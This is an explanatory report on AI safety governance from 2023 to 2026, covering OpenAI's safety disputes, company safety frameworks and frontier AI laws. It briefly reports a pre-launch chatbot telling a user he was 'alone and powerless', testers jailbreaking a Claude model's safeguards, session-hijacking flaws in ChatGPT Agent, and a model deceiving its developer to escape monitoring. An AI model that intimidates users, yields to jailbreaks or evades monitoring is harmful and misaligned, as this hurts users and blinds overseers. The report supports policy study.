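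Earlier reporting also supports part of the story. In February 2023, more than a year before Kokotajlo spoke publicly, Fortune (2023) described a user in India who had used an early version of the chatbot months before its launch. It told him he was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe him if he complained. The test and the missing approval are therefore well supported. Kokotajlo is still the main source for the claim that the safety board then did nothing.

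Rude messages to a few users did little damage, but the test exposed a weakness in the committee. It could review a model only if somebody submitted it, and it could not apply its thresholds to a test it didn't know about. Microsoft was supposed to submit the model, but it had its own access to the model and a product to launch.

OpenAI's directors had trouble getting information about the same committee. The Atlantic, drawing on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, reported that before dismissing Altman the directors had discovered a breach of the committee's procedures that he had not been forthcoming about. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarized the article, Sutskever told three directors that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI." Futurism reported that Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had once wrongly told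 her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If she is right, a model could skip a safety review because one senior executive believed another.

### The Superalignment team and its computers

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute means the specialized chips needed to train and run AI models, and researchers without enough of it cannot run large experiments.

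*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never came close to giving it 20%. The company's quarterly computing budgets gave the team far less. The team could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. These were technical managers, so researchers were again on both sides of the dispute.

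The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but it dissolved the team that month, with more than three years of the period left.

Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. The team's access to chips depended on the goodwill of executives, including Altman, whom Sutskever had just tried to dismiss. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control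 a stronger one.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned within days, and the company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other groups. Leike wrote in a series of posts that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a "breaking point" (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He said his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

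Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. But they described different work from his, with rigorous testing of models under development, strong security and close cooperation between safety researchers and those building new capabilities. They gave less weight to theoretical plans for controlling much more powerful systems. This approach has merit because researchers can check ideas against a model that exists. But it ties safety research to the company's products, and Leike was worried about systems that nobody yet knew how to control.

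By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He and Sutskever were among the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, and after he left, Alec Radford was the only signer still working at OpenAI.

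### The price of speaking

Employees who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticize it or reveal that this clause existed. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024 and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed." He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it. The threat may still have kept some people silent while it lasted, though nobody can count how many. In July a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that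 OpenAI's agreements had broken federal law.

On June 4, 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

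The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their models but had only weak obligations to tell governments. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and many of the dangers the signatories feared were legal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets. Their most contentious demand was that companies not punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

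OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. They also asked for a flowchart of the company's safety reviews showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. Their questions followed a former employee's complaint that OpenAI had rushed the safety work on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to meet a launch date.

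The signatories asked for protection when they shared evidence with people who might have a veto, but not for a veto of their own. Resignation had already proved a weak substitute for one. In November 2023, employees had taken four days to overturn a decision by the board, OpenAI's highest authority, by threatening to leave. Nearly all of them had made the threat together, and OpenAI could not have operated without them. The safety researchers who resigned in 2024 left a few at a time, and the company could keep building and selling models. Before the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic, where he could resume his research but had no say over what OpenAI released.

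## 2023 to 2026: company frameworks set thresholds and name who approves a release

While OpenAI's directors and safety researchers were losing their disputes, the leading AI companies began to publish safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. OpenAI published its framework on December 18 that year, three months after Anthropic's and four weeks after agreeing to take Altman back.

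A framework can give researchers influence without a veto, but only if executives cannot easily reinterpret its thresholds or move them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to assign responsibility for safety inside the company and to give trusted outsiders, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments were voluntary. Each company chose its own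 thresholds and did not need outside approval to release a model.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR looked for nine elements in each document and did not give scores. All 12 companies described ways of preventing misuse, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment. Eight, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but not Amazon or xAI, stated conditions for halting development.

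These counts show what companies wrote down, which is a low standard. Even the written thresholds can be hard to compare, as those for biological weapons show. OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's on whether it adds expected harm "at severe scale." Meta's depends on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, and so on what an attacker could do without it. xAI published numerical thresholds, which outsiders can check more easily, but described them as thresholds it "may utilize."

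### An invented model, from test to release

Suppose a company with a framework much like OpenAI's has trained a model called Heron. Under the framework, a model needs strong safeguards if it can find and exploit serious software flaws without an expert's help.

The company's researchers first turn that sentence into a test. They collect 200 programs with known flaws and decide that if a model breaks into at least half of them, it has probably crossed the threshold. They test a version of Heron that does not refuse harmful requests, because a skilled attacker might get around the refusals, and they give it good hacking tools. Heron breaks into 116 of the programs, or 58%.

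The researchers put this result in a capabilities report. They add that descriptions of 40 of the flaws were online before they trained Heron, so it may have memorized the answers. Heron broke into 37 of those 40 programs. It broke into 79 of the other 160, or just over 49%. Whether Heron crosses the threshold therefore depends on whether the 40 programs are counted.

The report goes to an advisory group of senior staff. The group could decide now whether Heron has crossed the threshold, but it asks for more evidence, so the company hires professional hackers to work with the model for two weeks. They use Heron to find a previously unknown flaw in a well-protected web browser. The group concludes that Heron has crossed the threshold, although no test score was decisive.

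Engineers then write a safeguards report. Their filter blocks 97% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 100 times still has about a 95% chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 9% per account, and the danger depends on how easily a banned attacker can open another. Even after estimating all of this, the engineers cannot calculate whether 9% is low enough.

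The advisory group recommends selling Heron only to security firms the company has vetted. The chief executive disagrees. A rival is about to release a similar model with a worse filter, and she thinks her own safeguards are sufficient. She approves a general release and accepts the residual risk.

The researchers got the threshold they wanted, but not the decision they wanted on the release. The advisory group has no right to appeal that decision. Researchers can report a breach of the framework, but rejecting the group's advice is not a breach. The board can reverse her decision if the directors hear about the disagreement in time and are willing to confront her.

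### Who decides at each company

The real procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most detailed published approval chains, look much like Heron's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025.

| Role | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
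| Drafts the assessment | Internal experts write a Risk Report | Staff write a capabilities report and a safeguards report |
| Advises | Internal reviewers and usually trusted outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates |
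| Can overrule | Nobody has a stated power to reverse an ordinary decision; the board and the trust learn of it afterwards | The board, whose safety committee can also halt a release |
| Amends the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the trust | The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes; company leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision |

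OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, decides whether the framework covers ambiguous cases, and judges whether safeguards are good enough. Its power to settle ambiguous cases partly addresses the weakness exposed by Microsoft's test in India, but the group can use that power only if it knows a model exists. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final call for the group. Leadership can also decide without consulting the group, which OpenAI writes "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'" In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported that Altman or his designee still made the final decision on releases.

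Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than any member of OpenAI's group, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Kaplan, its chief scientist and a co-founder. Kaplan was a researcher with formal authority over releases, but he was also a senior executive. Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

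The other large developers describe their approval chains in less detail. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a corporate governance body to accept the case for a model's safety before general release. In its February 2025 framework, Meta leaves the decision to senior managers and promises to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

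### OpenAI rewrites its framework

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes the first version of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023. Under the framework, researchers rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

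OpenAI used to get the score with safeguards by running its capability tests again on the protected model. In 2025 it called this approach flawed and dropped it. The criticism is reasonable, because a model that has learned to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if a determined user could get around the refusals. But the new method relies more on judgment, because the Safety Advisory Group must decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently." It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

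At the same time, OpenAI abolished the low and medium ratings, which it said had no practical role in the work. It stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. It kept its strictest rule, which requires it to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level and not resume until it has specified adequate safeguards.

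The chain of command barely changed between the two versions. In 2023, too, the Safety Advisory Group gave advice, company leadership made the decision and the board could reverse it. The later version gave OpenAI's executives more room for judgment, but researchers did not have the final decision in either one.

The most disputed addition allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

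A good argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on one model do little if an attacker can get the same help from another, as OpenAI had found with GPT-2. The danger is that several companies could use it in turn. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and a competitor's blocks 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% and still be more protective. A third company with a similar clause could then point to two weak filters instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

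Competitors can also affect a decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers, among other evidence, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's careless launch could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look more adequate than before. OpenAI would have to make a public announcement only if it formally lowered its requirements.

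In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical cybersecurity capability, which it still defined as it had in 2025.

### Anthropic makes its promise to pause conditional

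Anthropic made larger changes to its policy. The 2023 version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic made the first major revision in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change made sense technically, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or overstate an old one. But it also removed a check, because a board is easier to get around when it receives a finished argument than when it approves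 the test before anyone knows the result.

That revision retained the promise to use adequate protections. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to promptly reduce risk to acceptable levels if a model needed Level 3 protections that were not ready.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Many of the most demanding standards for more capable models are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

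Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It defines a highly capable model as one past its threshold for automating AI research. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the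 risk and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. That is probably when commercial pressure would be greatest and a binding promise to pause would matter most. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Critics objected to the loss of the earlier promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported an October 2026 exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Calvin listed the new version among the decisions that made him doubt the company, because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively.

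Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they do not address Calvin's complaint about what Anthropic is obliged to do. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision with whoever runs the company at the time.

The dispute is partly about what the old promise was for. If Anthropic would never have kept it in a close race, dropping it was honest, and other companies can now plan around what Anthropic will do. But a promise can be useful before anyone has to keep it. Anthropic says earlier versions of the policy forced teams to finish difficult safety work that competed with commercial priorities, and it hopes its new Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect. Anthropic grades its progress against the roadmap's public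 goals, but it describes them as goals rather than "hard commitments" and can revise them.

### More reports and more outside review

In return for the looser promise, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks its models pose a significant risk, it must say so even when competitors' models pose the same risk.

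The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained a say in one case. They too must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and a major part of its argument for continuing is that stopping would make little difference while competitors carried on.

In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of an Anthropic report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their own judgment of it, including whether Anthropic removed too much from the public version. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk.

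Outside reviewers cannot block a release. Anthropic may send them the report up to a week after giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days of sending it. By then the chief executive and the officer may have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust do theirs, and that it may later require this.

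### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, because progress at that speed could produce other dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. This threshold soon proved difficult to apply, because a company can measure the speed of progress, but it is much harder to show how much of it AI has caused.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a company's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain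 is 9 times in one year and 81 times in two. Doubling the rate would mean gaining 81 times in one year.

Anthropic changed this definition twice in 2026. In April it explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress level or reduce it. Anthropic said the threshold was supposed to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize."

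Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR examined a private version with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

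METR published that review on November 5. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for its new model Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

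This history gives some support to both sides of the argument about frameworks. Anthropic narrowed the definition a week before the date when METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the line, and a company that can rewrite its own threshold could do so to avoid an unwelcome finding. But Anthropic still made the finding four months later, under the new wording. Acting on a forecast was also more cautious than waiting for proof, since evidence of faster research arrives only after the research is done.

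The decision is hard to check, however, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. It also stopped METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models, because, it said, such details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers could learn how METR judged the evidence, but they could not repeat that judgment without the missing material.

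Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for the company to take on ambitious security projects, test systematically whether Claude pursues harmful goals, and log all critical AI development, with other AI systems searching the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. Meeting the threshold also triggers outside review of heavily edited Risk Reports and Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications."

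Anthropic also warns in its policy that, past this threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Claude already reviews the assessment of its own risks. Researchers have influence because they are the only people who understand the models, and they could lose some of it if the models do more of the testing.

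### What holds an executive to the policy

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of its own rules in its first year under its policy. It finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out standard ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, researchers did not design the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

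Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track the missing techniques better, but it also extended the deadline from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing, and dropped the fixed safety margin, because nobody could predict it reliably. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses, but the deadline did not constrain it very much, since it missed the deadline and then doubled it.

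By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. Some amendments loosened it, and others tightened it, such as the one that gave the trust a new power over reviewers. Amodei needs the board's approval to amend the policy. OpenAI's leadership can change its framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, unless the board intervenes. At both companies, the people the policy is supposed to restrain play a leading part in revising it.

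Employees are better placed to object than OpenAI's staff were in early 2024, and an executive who ignores a warning is more likely to face colleagues who know about it. Anthropic promises to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees. Until July 2026, it had promised to share them with all regular-clearance staff. Its employees can report violations anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to impose agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, a practice that had embarrassed OpenAI. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information.

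About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic could pass even if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read a worrying report, explained their reasoning and released the model anyway.

Published frameworks now have some legal force. California, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law. But both companies have written separate documents to meet their legal duties. Calvin complained that Anthropic's legal document was weaker than its voluntary policy and had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If a company leaves its most ambitious promises out of the legal document, it may risk only its reputation by breaking them.

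Reputation can still push a company to follow its framework. Anthropic would have found it hard to explain launching Claude Opus 4 without the stricter protections its policy required, but Amodei and Kaplan agreed with the decision to apply them. No framework is known to have stopped a release that a chief executive wanted, so the evidence that frameworks bind executives comes mainly from decisions executives were willing to make.

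Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. It also recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up research, developers install technical controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO," from evading the rules on how models may be used. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow some of its recommendations on its own, including this one.

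## 2023 to 2026: from voluntary testing to binding laws

Governments began by asking AI companies for access to their models. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks with the government and to protect unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies made similar promises that September. The promises were voluntary, and the White House set no penalty for breaking them.

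### Testers without a veto

In November 2023, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the British government launched the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Leading developers agreed to let governments examine new models before public release. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute that week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Both institutes depended on the companies' consent. The British one said it was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given it access to their models before release. In August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a launch.

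That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers attacked the safeguards with tricks that anyone could find online, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. They added that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. The institutes published their report four weeks after the model went on sale, and it was up to Anthropic to decide how much the weakness mattered.

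Such tests can still change a product. In 2025, US government testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Security flaws are an easy case because the developer and the tester both want them fixed, whereas a company may not want to hold back a model that a tester thinks is too dangerous to launch.

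### A reporting rule that lasted less than 15 months

On October 30, 2023, President Biden went beyond voluntary access by signing Executive Order 14110. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the order required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (An operation is one arithmetic calculation, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale.) The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's files and how the model performed in safety tests.

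Biden's order gave officials information but no right to approve or refuse a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), directs federal agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI development.

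Both governments soon dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks by agreement with companies. It also had to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Neither institute had ever had power over model releases, so the changes took none away. Executive Order 14409 sidelined the American center altogether in 2026.

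### Why California's first bill failed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models needing more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. A judge would have settled disputes between developers and the state over which risks were unreasonable.

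OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Among researchers outside the companies, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that it would harm academic and open research. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

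Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest developers, so size cannot have been his whole objection.

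The state's power over those developers had changed. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, including Li. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the experts strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener built their findings into his next bill, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of the law. SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is at least $10 million for any covered model.

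New York also weakened its bill before finalizing it. The legislature's first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an earlier Senate text required developers to test for that risk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original fines as up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final act dropped the release ban and cut the fines to a tenth of the original amounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the act also lost its provisions on outside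 audits and whistleblowers.

Legislators in both states had voted to put a legal limit on acceptable risk, and neither governor accepted it.

### Four laws compared

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with special duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026.

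| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who is covered | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations; the Commission can add other models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
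| What companies publish | A summary of training data, plus safety summaries where needed; the full framework and Model Report go to the AI Office | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
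| Audits | No annual audit; outside evaluators normally test the model | None | None | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Can the regulator stop a release? | Not in advance, but the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No | No | No |

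The European computing threshold, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is a tenth of the American one. The developer of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore have duties in Europe but none under the three state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the European threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

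The fines differ far more than the thresholds. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million under European law and $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, under California's. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in annual revenue must report incidents in all three states, but the states can fine only larger companies for failing to report.

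Incident deadlines also depend on what counts as an incident. If thieves copied a frontier model's files and nobody was hurt, a company following the European Code would have five days to report the breach. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the theft becomes reportable when it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable in California before anyone is harmed, if it clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

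### The company chooses the threshold

All three state laws require a large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework, but the developer writes it. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, but the state sets no minimum for them.

The invented model Heron broke into 58% of a set of flawed programs. If its developer's framework requires strong safeguards at 50%, the developer must apply them or risk a fine. If the framework sets the threshold at 90%, the developer can lawfully release Heron without them. The developer could also raise the threshold from 50% to 90% before the launch, and would then have 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

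SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. That threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people. But legislators used their definition to specify which risks a framework must cover, and left companies to decide how much of those risks to accept. If a developer judged a 1% annual chance of such an incident acceptable, SB 53 itself would not stop the developer.

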